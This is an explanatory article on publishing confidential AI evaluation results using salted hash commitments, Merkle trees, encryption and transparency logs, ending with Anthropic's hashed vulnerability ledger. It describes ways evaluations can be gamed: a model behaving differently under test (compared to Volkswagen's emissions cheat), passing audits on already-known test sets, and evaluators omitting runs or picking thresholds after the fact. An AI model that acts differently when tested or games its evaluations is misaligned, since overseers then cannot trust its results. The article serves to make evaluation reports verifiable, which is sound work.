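# Publishing confidential AI evaluation results so that anyone can check them and only named recipients can read them

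## What can be checked about a report that cannot be read

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, such as a set of exam questions, a hacking exercise, or a trial in which people attempt a task with the model's help. An evaluation report describes the testers' methods, findings and conclusions. The large AI companies usually publish such reports, often called "model cards" or "system cards", when they release a new model, and cite them as evidence of how dangerous the model is. Some of what goes into a report is unsafe or unwise to publish, so evaluators need a way to issue reports that anyone can check but only chosen people can read in full. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting and authenticating information, provides part of the solution, and the rest depends on trust in particular people and institutions.

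The full version is the complete report, and the public version is the shortened or redacted text that everyone may read. A named recipient is a person or body listed in advance as entitled to the full version or a stated part of it.

### What a report holds, and why parts of it stay private

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, in consultation with 23 experts. Their checklist is a good guide to what a full report contains. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

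- the threat that the test bears on, with a sample question and answer
- the number, format and grading of the questions
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability
- the scores, with their uncertainty
- a baseline to compare them with, such as the scores of human experts
- the conclusions, including any notable disagreement about them

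Published reports vary in the details they include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard and found that each included some useful details that the others lacked.

Some gaps have a good reason, such as keeping test questions secret because they lose their value once a model has seen them. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks released in August 2024, became a standard benchmark for new models. By February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that tasks and solutions had leaked into training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, three leading models could reproduce some of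 the original fixes from memory. An evaluator who wants to keep questions fresh has to hide them from the developer too, which is difficult because outside evaluators commonly reach the model through the developer's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this risk of exposure as the reason o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and never on the fully private set.

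Hazardous details are withheld because readers could misuse them, rather than to keep them out of a model's training data. McCaslin and colleagues include a mock question about modifying a pathogen, in which they black out the pathogen's name, the target gene and roughly 600 words of laboratory protocol. They leave the task's structure and difficulty rank visible so that an outsider can still judge how hard the test is.

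A model under test may find a real security flaw in software that millions of people run, and a precise description would help attackers exploit it until the maintainers patch it. Bucknall and colleagues note that details of the model's own safeguards also help people get around them.

The last reason for confidentiality is to protect trade secrets: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture, training methods and data. This reason is the easiest to abuse, because an outsider has little way to tell a valuable secret from an embarrassing one.

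These secrets also need protection for different lengths of time. A description of a flaw becomes harmless once the flaw is patched, and a test question can be published once the evaluator retires the test, but a protocol for a dangerous pathogen stays dangerous. Evaluators can therefore release some reports in full after a few months, but can never fully release others.

Five parties have a stake in a confidential evaluation report. The developer builds the model. The evaluator tests it, and may be a team inside the developer, an outside organisation or a government institute. The regulator may have a legal right to see more than others do. Other recipients, such as a large customer or an independent reviewer, may get all or part of the report by agreement. The public gets only the parts that are not confidential.

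The developer and the evaluator may also want to keep information from each other. Bucknall and colleagues say a "mutual privacy problem" exists when each needs to learn something that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator would like to inspect the model's weights, which the developer will not show. The developer wants to watch what the evaluator does on its servers, but the evaluator does not want its questions seen.

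### Five checks on one invented report

Suppose a developer, Alder, hires an evaluator, Brook, to test a new model. Brook asks it 1,000 questions about laboratory troubleshooting and treats a score of 70.0% or more as a sign of danger. In the full version of the report, Brook gives the model's score as 61.4% and concludes that it falls below the danger mark. The public version includes the conclusion but omits the questions, the answers and the score. A reader can ask five questions about this report, and a yes to one does not answer the next.

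**Is the report unchanged?** An integrity check establishes whether the regulator's copy matches, byte for byte, the report Brook issued. Such checks are not routine. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes an evaluation tool whose current release produces unsigned files that "any party in the chain could edit", with hashing and signing still planned. Even where the check is available, it cannot detect errors made before the report was issued. If someone at Brook typed 61.4 when the test had produced 71.4, every recipient's copy would contain the wrong result and still match the issued report.

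**When was the report fixed?** The date matters because Brook could have chosen the danger threshold of 70.0 after seeing the score. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state whether testers set such thresholds before or after the run. An unaltered file could date from any day, and a date typed on the cover is only a claim. A reliable record, however, could show that the full version existed on 3 March, a week before Alder released the model.

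**Is anything left out?** Brook may have run the test three times by 3 March, scored 61.4, 72.0 and 73.5, and reported only the lowest. If Brook marks its redactions, readers of the public version can see where something was removed. But if Brook omits a run from the full version, even the regulator cannot tell from the report that it is missing. A second tester would help, but there rarely is one. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-and-benchmark pairs. In 51.9% of the groups where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold.

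**Was the test run as described?** Even if the record of runs is complete, Alder may have connected Brook to a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues see a commercial incentive for this swap and compare it with the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's cars carried software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would hardly need detection software, since it usually knows when a test is under way and runs the system itself.

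Outsiders could in principle catch a discrepancy in how a test was run by repeating it, but most lack the information to do so. Reuel and colleagues found at least one basic setting missing from 96.5% of the results they grouped by model, benchmark and metric. Signed records solve only part of this problem. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026), a vendor's paper on a memory system for chatbots, offers signed files that let others replay the final step, where a model answers from prepared evidence. The software that prepared the evidence is private, so outsiders cannot repeat that part.

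**Do the conclusions follow?** This is a check on judgement, and a report can fail it after passing every other check. Brook's questions might have faulty answer keys or test the wrong skill. SWE-bench Verified suffered from contamination, and many of its tests also rejected correct solutions. The Decoder reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were only part of the set, were faulty. No one had tampered with the published scores, which accurately recorded the results of a bad measurement. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, add that a model can pass an audit on a test set its developer already knew and do far worse on fresh data. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their whole standard even when the evaluation in it is badly flawed, but the standard gives a reviewer enough detail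 to notice the flaws.

### Hashes, and why they need salt

Cryptography provides strong evidence of whether a report has been altered and useful evidence of its date. It helps somewhat in checking completeness, but hardly at all in assessing judgement. Most of these checks depend on the hash.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. The widely used formula SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". If Brook publishes the hash of its full version, a recipient can compute the hash of the copy they received and check that the two match. This works because nobody can feasibly construct a different file that fits a given hash, and nobody, including Brook, can feasibly prepare two files that share one. If Brook could prepare two such files, it could write a version with 61.4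 and a version with 71.4, publish their common hash, and later produce whichever suited it.

Publishing the hash of a short secret is not safe. A hash cannot be run backwards, but anyone can hash every possible value and look for the match. Suppose Brook publishes the hash of its score, a number from 0.0 to 100.0 with one decimal. A competitor can hash all 1,001 possible scores in a fraction of a second on a laptop. Hashing the whole report instead may not help. If the public version shows every word except the score, and the competitor can rebuild the file exactly, it can try each score in the blank and hash the result.

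The remedy is a salt, which is random data added before hashing. Brook draws a long random number, puts it in front of "61.4" and hashes the two together. The competitor now has to guess the salt as well as the score. The IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, recommends at least 128 random bits in its standard for credentials that a holder can reveal piece by piece. That makes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts for every possible score, and trying them all for one score would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second. The standard also requires a new salt for each item. If Brook reused a salt, two models with the same score would have the same hash, and anyone who learned one score would know the other.

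### Commitments

A salted hash can serve as a commitment: a published value that fixes a hidden text and can later be opened to that text alone. Luck and colleagues write it as *com* = Commit(*m*; *ρ*), where *m* is the message and *ρ* the randomness, which here is the salt. They require two properties:

- Hiding: *com* leaks nothing about *m*.
- Binding: nobody can feasibly open the same *com* to two different messages.

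Brook could use a commitment for its danger mark. On 1 February, before the test, it publishes a commitment to "70.0". Alder cannot read the mark, so it cannot tune the model to land just under it. In March Brook reveals the text and the salt. Anyone can then recompute the value, so Brook cannot pretend that the mark was 60.0. The format has to fix the length of the salt. Otherwise Brook can move the boundary between salt and message, so that a salt ending in 1 followed by "0.5" becomes a shorter salt followed by "10.5".

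Nobody has to open a binding commitment, which makes it possible to cheat. Brook can publish commitments to 50.0, 60.0 and 70.0 in three obscure places, then open only the convenient one and never mention the other two. Each commitment is sound on its own, so checking the opened one does not reveal the cheating.

### Signatures and encryption

A hash alone also doesn't show who published it, so anyone who can replace the report on a website can replace the hash beside it. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. Brook computes the signature from the file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key so that anyone can verify the signature. If someone changes 61.4 to 51.4 in the file, the signature no longer verifies, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one. Readers need to get Brook's public key from a source they trust,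 because a forger can easily publish a key under Brook's name. A signature also doesn't reliably show when the file was signed, since Brook can sign it today and write last month's date in it.

With public-key encryption, the regulator publishes its public key, Brook encrypts the full version with it, and only the regulator's private key can decrypt the file. Brook could then post the encrypted file publicly without revealing the score of 61.4 to anyone else. If the same text always produced the same encrypted file, a competitor could repeat the guessing attack by encrypting all 1,001 possible scores with the public key and comparing the results. Sound methods prevent this by adding fresh randomness to every encryption. Encryption cannot stop the regulator, or any other named recipient, from leaking the report after decrypting it.

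### Transparency logs

Readers need a shared public record to catch the trick with three commitments, or to date a report without taking Brook's word. A transparency log is a list that people can add entries to, but nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. In a simple version, a chain, the log hashes entry 1, then hashes that result together with entry 2, then hashes the new result with entry 3. If the operator later changes entry 1, the final value also changes, and everyone who noted the old value can detect the change. In practice, logs commonly arrange the hashes as a tree, which keeps the proof for a single entry short.

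*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for such logs, compares registration to notarization. The issuer submits a signed statement, which may be encrypted. The log checks it against a stated policy, adds it to the list and returns a signed receipt that anyone can verify later without contacting the log. If Brook registers its report on 3 March, the receipt supports the claim that the report existed by then, though it might be older.

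The log's operator can also cheat, by showing one list to the regulator and another to the public. This is called equivocation in the standard, and readers can guard against it by comparing the values they have received. The mathematics makes a deletion detectable, provided somebody keeps the old values and checks the log against them. It does not prevent deletion, although Microsoft, which runs a service of this kind for signed statements about software, describes its log as doing so.

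If everyone uses the same log, it lists Brook's three commitments of 1 February together under Brook's name, and people can ask about the two that Brook never opened. But the log holds only what people submit, so if Brook never registers the runs that scored 72.0 and 73.5, they won't appear in it. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", though it does hold them accountable for what they registered.

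## How to publish one report that everyone can check and only some can read

Brook wants the public to read some of its report on Alder's model, a second evaluator to read more, and the regulator to read all of it. Brook can publish a single hash that covers the whole report. Each reader checks the parts they hold against that hash, so everyone knows their parts come from the same text. If Brook wrote three separate documents instead, a reader of the short one couldn't tell whether it was consistent with the long one.

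Call the second evaluator Cairn, and suppose the report has ten parts:

| Part | Contents | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose of the test and version of the model | Everyone |
| 2 | Number, format and grading of the questions | Everyone |
| 3 | The danger mark of 70.0% and when Brook set it | Everyone |
| 4 | Conclusion | Everyone |
| 5 | The score of 61.4% and its uncertainty | Cairn, regulator |
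| 6 | Scores of human experts on the same questions | Cairn, regulator |
| 7 | How Brook tried to draw out the model's full ability | Cairn, regulator |
| 8 | The 1,000 questions, the model's answers and the grades | Regulator |
| 9 | Hazardous laboratory detail | Regulator |
| 10 | Trade secrets that Alder shared for the test | Regulator |

### A commitment for each part

For each part, Brook draws a new random salt and hashes it together with the text:

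*cᵢ* = H(0 ‖ *rᵢ* ‖ *mᵢ*)

Here *mᵢ* is the text of part *i*, *rᵢ* is its salt, H is SHA-256, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The 0 marks the input as a part of the report, which matters once Brook combines hashes. This produces ten 32-byte commitments, which Brook can publish without revealing any of the text. To open part 5, Brook gives the reader *m₅* and *r₅*, and the reader recomputes *c₅*.

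Digital credentials use the same method. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell) specifies a format in which an issuer salts and hashes each item in a credential and signs the hashes. The holder can then prove their date of birth without showing their address. The IETF published the format in November 2025 as a Proposed Standard, the entry level of its standards track. *SPICE SD-CWT* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to the compact binary format that the newest transparency logs use, and was still a draft in June 2025.

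Brook has to choose how to divide the report, because it can only open a whole part. If the score and the questions were in the same part, Cairn couldn't see one without the other. Reuel and colleagues trace every reported score along a path from a family of benchmarks down to one benchmark, a subset of its questions and a metric. Brook could divide the report the same way, so that it can open the score for one topic while keeping the others closed.

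Brook also has to decide which bytes to hash. If a recipient opens a PDF and saves it again, the words stay the same but the hash changes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes recording two hashes, one of the original file and one of a plain version without metadata, comments or hidden layers. Bicakci is concerned with applicants who hide instructions to an AI grader in their proposals, but the two hashes would also help Brook's readers, who could use the first to detect any change to the file and the second to confirm that re-saving it was harmless.

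### One value for the whole report

With ten parts, Brook can simply hash the list of commitments:

*R* = H(*c₁* ‖ *c₂* ‖ … ‖ *c₁₀*)

A reader who has part 4 recomputes *c₄*, takes the other nine values from the published list, and checks that all ten together give *R*. The list is only 320 bytes long.

Long lists become awkward. A separate commitment for each of the 1,000 questions would make the list 32,000 bytes long, and a log with a million entries would need 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, keeps the proofs short by hashing the values in pairs:

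*N* = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

Brook keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value is left, called the root. Each pair starts with 1 and each part starts with 0, so a cheat can't pass off two joined hashes as the text of a part. To check a single part, a reader needs one neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, at most ten hashes for 1,000 parts and twenty for a million.

In the tree for the ten-part report, parts 1 to 8 form one branch and parts 9 and 10 form another. Write *N*(1–4) for the value that covers parts 1 to 4, and so on. Then:

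*R* = H(1 ‖ *N*(1–8) ‖ *N*(9–10))

After Brook signs *R*, anyone can remove parts of the signed document without invalidating the signature. Cryptographers call this a redactable signature. *Homomorphic Signature Schemes* (Johnson, Molnar, Song and Wagner, 2002) describes a version built on a hash tree. An international standard on redacting signed data began to appear in 2021.

Some redactable signatures also hide that anyone removed something. Brook should avoid these, because its readers need to see where parts are missing. The IETF credential standard has a similar option called decoy digests, where the issuer mixes in random values so that nobody can count the hidden items. That protects the holder of a credential, but in an evaluation report it would let Brook claim that a hidden part was only a decoy.

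### Encrypting once for several readers

Public-key encryption is slow on large files, so Brook uses it only to protect keys. It puts parts 5 to 7 and their salts in one bundle and encrypts the bundle with a random key *K₁*, using a fast ordinary cipher. It encrypts parts 8 to 10 and their salts with another key, *K₂*. Then it wraps the keys, meaning that it encrypts them with the recipients' public keys:

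- for Cairn: *K₁*
- for the regulator: *K₁* and *K₂*

Brook encrypts the second bundle only once, even if it holds 200 megabytes of transcripts. Each additional recipient adds one wrapped key, which takes 80 bytes in a common configuration of Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE). The Internet Research Task Force published HPKE in 2022 as RFC 9180, which is an informational document and not a formal standard. Formal standards do build on it, including the one for encrypted group messaging.

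Brook could post the encrypted bundles publicly, or it could post only their hashes and deliver the files privately. Public posting makes the bundles easy to obtain and hard to withdraw, but anyone can save a copy and wait for a key to leak or for the cipher to be broken. That makes it a poor choice for hazardous detail such as part 9. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a proposal for policing AI treaties between rival states, describes a stricter design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored data centre, even in encrypted form.

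### Signing and logging

Brook now writes a public cover sheet with the report's name, the root *R*, the number and titles of the parts, the named recipients and what each may open, and the hashes of the two encrypted bundles. It signs the cover sheet and registers it in a transparency log. The titles need care, because a title like "Unpatched flaw in Alder's login system" would already help an attacker.

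The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for catching forged website certificates. The first specification dates from 2013, and Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in the logs since 2018. Birkholz and colleagues generalise the idea to signed statements of any kind in the architecture known as SCITT, for supply chain integrity, transparency and trust. They wrote it with software suppliers in mind, but several of its rules would suit an evaluator:

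- An issuer can register only the hash of a statement that is too sensitive to send to the log.
- Every entry names its subject as well as its issuer, so a reader can look up everything Brook has registered about Alder's model.
- An issuer can register the same statement in several logs and collect a receipt from each.
- Readers should reject any signed statement that has no receipt from a log they trust.

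If the regulator follows the last rule, Brook can't show it a report privately without leaving a public trace. But the trace itself reveals information. Birkholz and colleagues warn that metadata can reveal the order in which people built and uploaded things. A competitor who sees Brook register a report on an unknown Alder model will guess that a release is near.

The architecture became a Proposed Standard in June 2026, but the supporting documents are not yet finished. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group's status page, showed in late November 2026 that the specification for interacting with a log was in final editing. The approving committee was due to consider a format for receipts on 17 December. The page also lists 39 related documents. Nearly all are individuals' drafts that have no official standing, and many concern AI agents.

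One of those drafts adapts the format proposed in Manifund's *PRML* so that evaluators can register their test criteria before a run, as Brook could do with its danger mark.

### What each reader can check

A member of the public downloads the cover sheet, the log's receipt, parts 1 to 4 with their salts, and two further hashes, *N*(5–8) and *N*(9–10). They compute *N*(1–4) from the text and then:

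*R′* = H(1 ‖ H(1 ‖ *N*(1–4) ‖ *N*(5–8)) ‖ *N*(9–10))

If *R′* equals the *R* on the signed cover sheet, the four parts are exactly those Brook registered. The receipt dates the report, and the cover sheet shows that six parts remain closed. These checks don't show whether the closed parts support the conclusion or contain anything sensible.

Cairn opens seven parts and needs two hashes, *c₈* and *N*(9–10), to compute the same root. It can see that the score of 61.4% falls below the mark and judge whether the uncertainty is small enough for that gap to be meaningful. It can also compare the model with the human experts and look for weaknesses in how Brook ran the test. If Cairn then publishes an opinion that quotes *R*, the public knows which report the opinion is about.

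The regulator opens all ten parts and rebuilds the root without help. It can count the grades in part 8 and check that 614 of the 1,000 answers are marked correct. It can also look for faulty answer keys, but it can't check for runs that Brook left out.

Brook can share more parts later. After it retires its questions, for example, it can publish part 8 with its salt, and anyone can check that part against the root from years before. If Brook and the regulator have both lost the salt by then, nobody can ever open that commitment.

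A recipient can also open parts to others without Brook's permission, and the salts make such a leak more damaging. If someone at the regulator passes *m₁₀* and *r₁₀* to one of Alder's competitors, the competitor can verify that the trade secrets are the genuine text from Brook's report.

### Files that don't contain the report

Nothing so far forces Brook to encrypt the right thing. It could fill the second bundle with random bytes, and the public would see a correctly signed hash of a useless file. The regulator would find out on decrypting it, so the simplest repair is to have the regulator report what it found. It rebuilds the root from the decrypted parts and signs a receipt:

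Sign(regulator's key; *R*, "parts 1–10 opened and matched", date)

The regulator registers this receipt in the log next to the report. If no receipt has appeared by an agreed deadline, the public can ask why. The receipt proves only that the regulator says it has the text, not that it agrees with the conclusion. A recipient colluding with Brook could also sign for a meaningless file.

Receipts also help when the two sides blame each other. If the regulator says the file was junk and Brook insists it was fine, Brook can hand over the parts and salts again in front of an arbiter, who can check whether they match *R*. This check doesn't depend on what happened to the first delivery.

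In verifiable encryption, the sender attaches a proof that the encrypted file contains the text behind a public commitment. Anyone can check the proof without decrypting the file or waiting for a recipient to do so. *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms* (Camenisch and Shoup, 2003) gives an efficient method for certain short mathematical values. Long documents are much harder. SHA-256 processes a file in blocks of 64 bytes, so a 200-megabyte bundle has about three million blocks, and a general-purpose proof has to cover tens of thousands of elementary steps for each one. Brook might reasonably do this for the score, but not for the transcripts. The proof shows only that the encrypted text matches the commitment, so it would not detect whether Brook had committed to nonsense.

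A subtler trick gives two recipients different texts from one encrypted file. With many popular ciphers, including AES-GCM, someone who chooses two keys can build a file that decrypts without error under both, but to different contents. Brook could then send one key to Cairn and the other to the regulator, and both would confirm that they had the file whose hash is on the cover sheet. *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs, Ristenpart and Woodage, 2018) demonstrates an attack on Facebook's encrypted messaging that used this weakness to send an abusive image that the recipient could see but couldn't properly report.

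Key-committing encryption prevents the trick by tying each encrypted file to a single key. Brook could get much the same effect by putting a commitment to each key on the cover sheet, so that both recipients can check the key they received. In the ten-part scheme, the recipients can already detect the swap from the commitments to the parts, because two different texts can't both match *c₅*. But this works only if they recompute *R* from the decrypted text; comparing the hashes of the encrypted files isn't enough.

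### A log that shows two lists

An operator can equivocate by showing the regulator a list that includes Brook's report and showing everyone else a list of the same length without it. The regulator's receipt still verifies, because it proves only that the entry belongs to some list the operator signed.

Each list has its own root, so the operator has signed two different roots for lists of the same length. Anyone who has both signed roots can prove the cheating to others, who don't need to trust whoever found it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that nobody can frame an operator this way as long as the operator protects the log's signing key. The difficulty is getting both roots to the same person. Independent witnesses can help by signing each new root after checking that entries have only been added to the list, and readers can then refuse any root with too few witness signatures. Registering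 in several logs also helps, because all of their operators would have to take part in the cheating.

If a thief steals the key that a log uses to sign receipts, the architecture allows the log's operator to roll the list back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts under a new key. This is an exception to the list being append-only, and readers who kept old roots will want a public explanation when it happens. If the thief steals Brook's key instead, they can sign and backdate a false report, but they can't backdate a receipt, so reports that Brook registered before the theft remain credible.

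### Recipients who leave or leak

Brook can't take back a text that someone has already decrypted. If Cairn's contract ends in June, Brook can leave Cairn out when it wraps the key for the next report, but Cairn still has parts 5 to 7 of this one. Similarly, replacing a recipient's stolen key doesn't protect old bundles. The thief can still open any copy they have of a bundle whose key Brook wrapped with the stolen one, which is another reason to keep the bundles off public websites. Brook could let the regulator read the most dangerous material only on a supervised computer, though a reader can still remember or photograph it.

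Brook can still deter leaks by watermarking the copies. Each recipient gets slightly different wording or spacing, so a leaked copy can be traced to its source. But different copies have different hashes, and the scheme depends on everyone having the same hash. Putting the marks in the formatting and hashing an unformatted version, as Bicakci does, would restore the common hash, but a leaker can strip out the formatting just as easily.

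Brook can keep a common root if it commits to both wordings in advance. It picks 20 sentences in part 8, writes two equivalent versions of each, and gives each version its own commitment in the tree. Each recipient of part 8 gets one version of each sentence, in a different combination. Twenty choices between two versions allow about a million combinations, and every copy matches the same *R*. The regulator should receive both versions of each sentence, because otherwise Brook could give them different meanings.

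A leaker can defeat the watermark by paraphrasing, but the paraphrase won't match any commitment, so they can't prove that it is genuine. To prove it, they have to publish the exact sentences and salts they received, which identify them. Two leakers who compare copies can find the marks and mix their versions to make the leak harder to trace.

### Opening entries at random

Cairn isn't entitled to read part 8, but its opinion would be more credible if it could check some of the grading. The regulator is allowed to read all of part 8 but may lack the staff to study 1,000 answers. Brook can let both check a sample by giving each question, with its answer and grade, a separate commitment within part 8. After Brook registers the root, someone else picks a few entries at random for Brook to open.

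Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, uses this method to check what a rival state does with its AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating the records with devices on a data centre's cables that hash everything going in or out. The inspecting state would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data.

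In Cankaya's design, the inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into a sealed computing room inside the data centre. There, at least three sets of computers, including one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, re-run the work and screen it for forbidden uses. They release a result only if their outputs match, and that result can be as small as a list of the hashes they checked. The design is a working draft that Cankaya published to attract criticism, and several of its components don't exist yet.

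If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and the checker opens *k* at random, the chance of hitting at least one false entry is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

Each opened entry is sound with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* are sound with probability (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*, and the formula gives the chance that at least one is false. If 5% of entries are false and 60 are opened, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The size of the collection hardly matters. Cankaya calculates that 300 clean checks support 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the entries are false, whether there are ten thousand entries or ten billion. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean checks.

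The chance of catching Brook depends on how much it changes the score. To report a true score of 71.4% as 61.4%, it must falsify 100 of the 1,000 grades, and 60 openings would expose it with a probability above 99%. To report 70.0% as 69.9%, it needs to falsify only one grade, which the same 60 openings would find about 6% of the time. Scores close to the danger mark therefore need a full check.

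Brook must not be able to choose or predict the sample, so the沒sample has to depend on something Brook can't know when it registers the report, such as a random number that the regulator draws the next day. The root *R* is unsuitable, even though Brook has fixed it by then. Before registering the report, Brook could change a salt, compute a new root, look at which entries that root selects, and repeat until the selection misses all the false ones. With 100 false entries and 60 openings, it would succeed after several hundred attempts, which take a computer very little time.

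Brook must also have no easy way to refuse. Otherwise, Brook would declare the false entries too hazardous to open. In Cankaya's design, an owner who can't produce the data behind a hash, or who produces data that doesn't match, fails the challenge outright. If re-running the work gives a different result, that leads to an investigation instead, because the cause may be a technical fault. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how the investigation will proceed, so that a cheat can't blame every mismatch on a technical fault and a harmless fault doesn't wreck the agreement.

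The formula assumes that a checker recognises a false entry on sight. Cairn would notice if Brook had graded a correct answer as wrong, but not if Brook had made up an answer before hashing it, because the invented text would match its commitment. The treaty design has an advantage here because devices on the cables create the hashes and the owner can't influence them, whereas Brook writes both the entries and the hashes.

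Random opening also can't reveal that the runs that scored 72.0 and 73.5 were left out. *Agent Qualification* (Schrock, 2026), a draft standard for certifying AI agents, requires a hash over the full set of test results, so that dropping a failed one changes the hash. This works only if someone recorded the failure. For failures that nobody recorded, *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), another draft on the IETF's site, calls for a second record from another party.

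For Brook's test, that party could be Alder, whose servers handled every question. If Alder registers a signed count of the requests it received from Brook, three runs will appear as 3,000 requests, and the regulator can ask why the report accounts for only 1,000. If Alder also prefers the low score, it has no reason to register an honest count, so the second record would have to come from someone with less at stake, such as the company that hosts Alder's servers.

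## Anthropic's public list of hashed vulnerability findings

Since April 2026 Anthropic has published hashes of security flaws that its models found but that it can't yet describe. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release generally because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The evidence for that skill was mostly flaws in real programs. Over 99% of them were still unpatched, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes for some of them and promised to give the specifics once a fix was in place, in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

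### The first fifteen hashes

The April post lists 15 hashes, seven of written reports and eight of "proofs of concept", which are working demonstrations of a flaw. Each has a rough label, such as "Lock screen bypass on smart phone", that gives the kind of target without naming the product. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of telling the affected party. In a copy of the post from 17 July, none of the 15 had been replaced. Anthropic may still have been on time, since the link for a flaw reported on 7 April was not due until 20 August.

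In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes don't prove anything about the files' contents, and that the files "could be empty". Readers can rule out empty files, because the post uses the 224-bit version of SHA-3, which turns an empty file into a hash beginning 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 hashes begins that way. This check would not rule out a file containing only a space.

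### One entry from hash to publication

On 22 May Anthropic opened a dashboard with a much longer list, the disclosure ledger. Each finding in the ledger has its own hash, and there is no common root like the one on Brook's cover sheet.

In the edition Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, the newest entry has a hash beginning 7a7d464d009b, a commitment date of 1 November and the status "pre-disclosure". The public gets nothing else until Anthropic sends a report to the affected software's maintainers. Anthropic then adds a discovery date and severity ratings, and changes the status to "disclosed". Several entries dated 31 October already had the status "disclosed", and both Claude and an outside firm had rated them "high".

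The word "disclosed" on the list is easy to misread as "made public". The day after the launch, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the word means "reported to maintainers", and that a flaw with this label is still secret.

When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic adds the finding's identifier, the project's name and the bug class (a standard category of flaw). The identifier links to a card with the committed text. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for flaws reported before 2027. For later reports, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a patch comes out. It can extend these periods and generally waits 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details.

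Anthropic never opens some entries. It may withdraw a finding because it was wrong, because others already knew of the flaw, or because someone edited the details, which produces a new hash. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the old hash and its date stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, and duplicates of Anthropic's own findings also stay. This helps guard against making many commitments and opening only the convenient ones, because readers can at least count those that were never opened.

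Two groups read the details early. Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic reproduce a finding, judge whether it is real and how severe it is, and write a report. The maintainers receive that report, or sometimes one that no outside firm has checked. Neither group publishes a receipt like the one Brook's regulator signs, so the public can't tell whether the text a maintainer received is the text that was hashed.

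### Checking an opened entry

The committed text is a JSON file containing the project, title, description, location of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, severity ratings, several dates, and a SHA-256 hash of the proof of concept. To check an entry, a reader downloads this file from the finding's card, computes its SHA-3-512 hash, and compares all 128 hexadecimal digits with the ledger. The file has to follow Anthropic's format exactly, with its fields in sorted order and no spaces between them.

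Anthropic's list of fields doesn't include a salt. For a detailed finding this probably does little harm, since an attacker would have to guess several paragraphs of technical prose word for word, as well as the hash of a file they don't have. The risk is greater for sparse entries, because Anthropic records unknown fields as empty, which leaves an attacker less to guess. With a random salt in every file, nobody would have to judge which entries are long enough to be safe.

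### Seven counts that measure different things

The November dashboard contains several totals that are easy to confuse:

| Count on 2 November 2026 | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude models produced |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that the outside firms checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real |
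| Reported | 5,087 | Findings that went to maintainers |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers responded to |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings that maintainers fixed |
| Ledger entries | 7,349 | Hashes of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, including withdrawn and duplicate ones |

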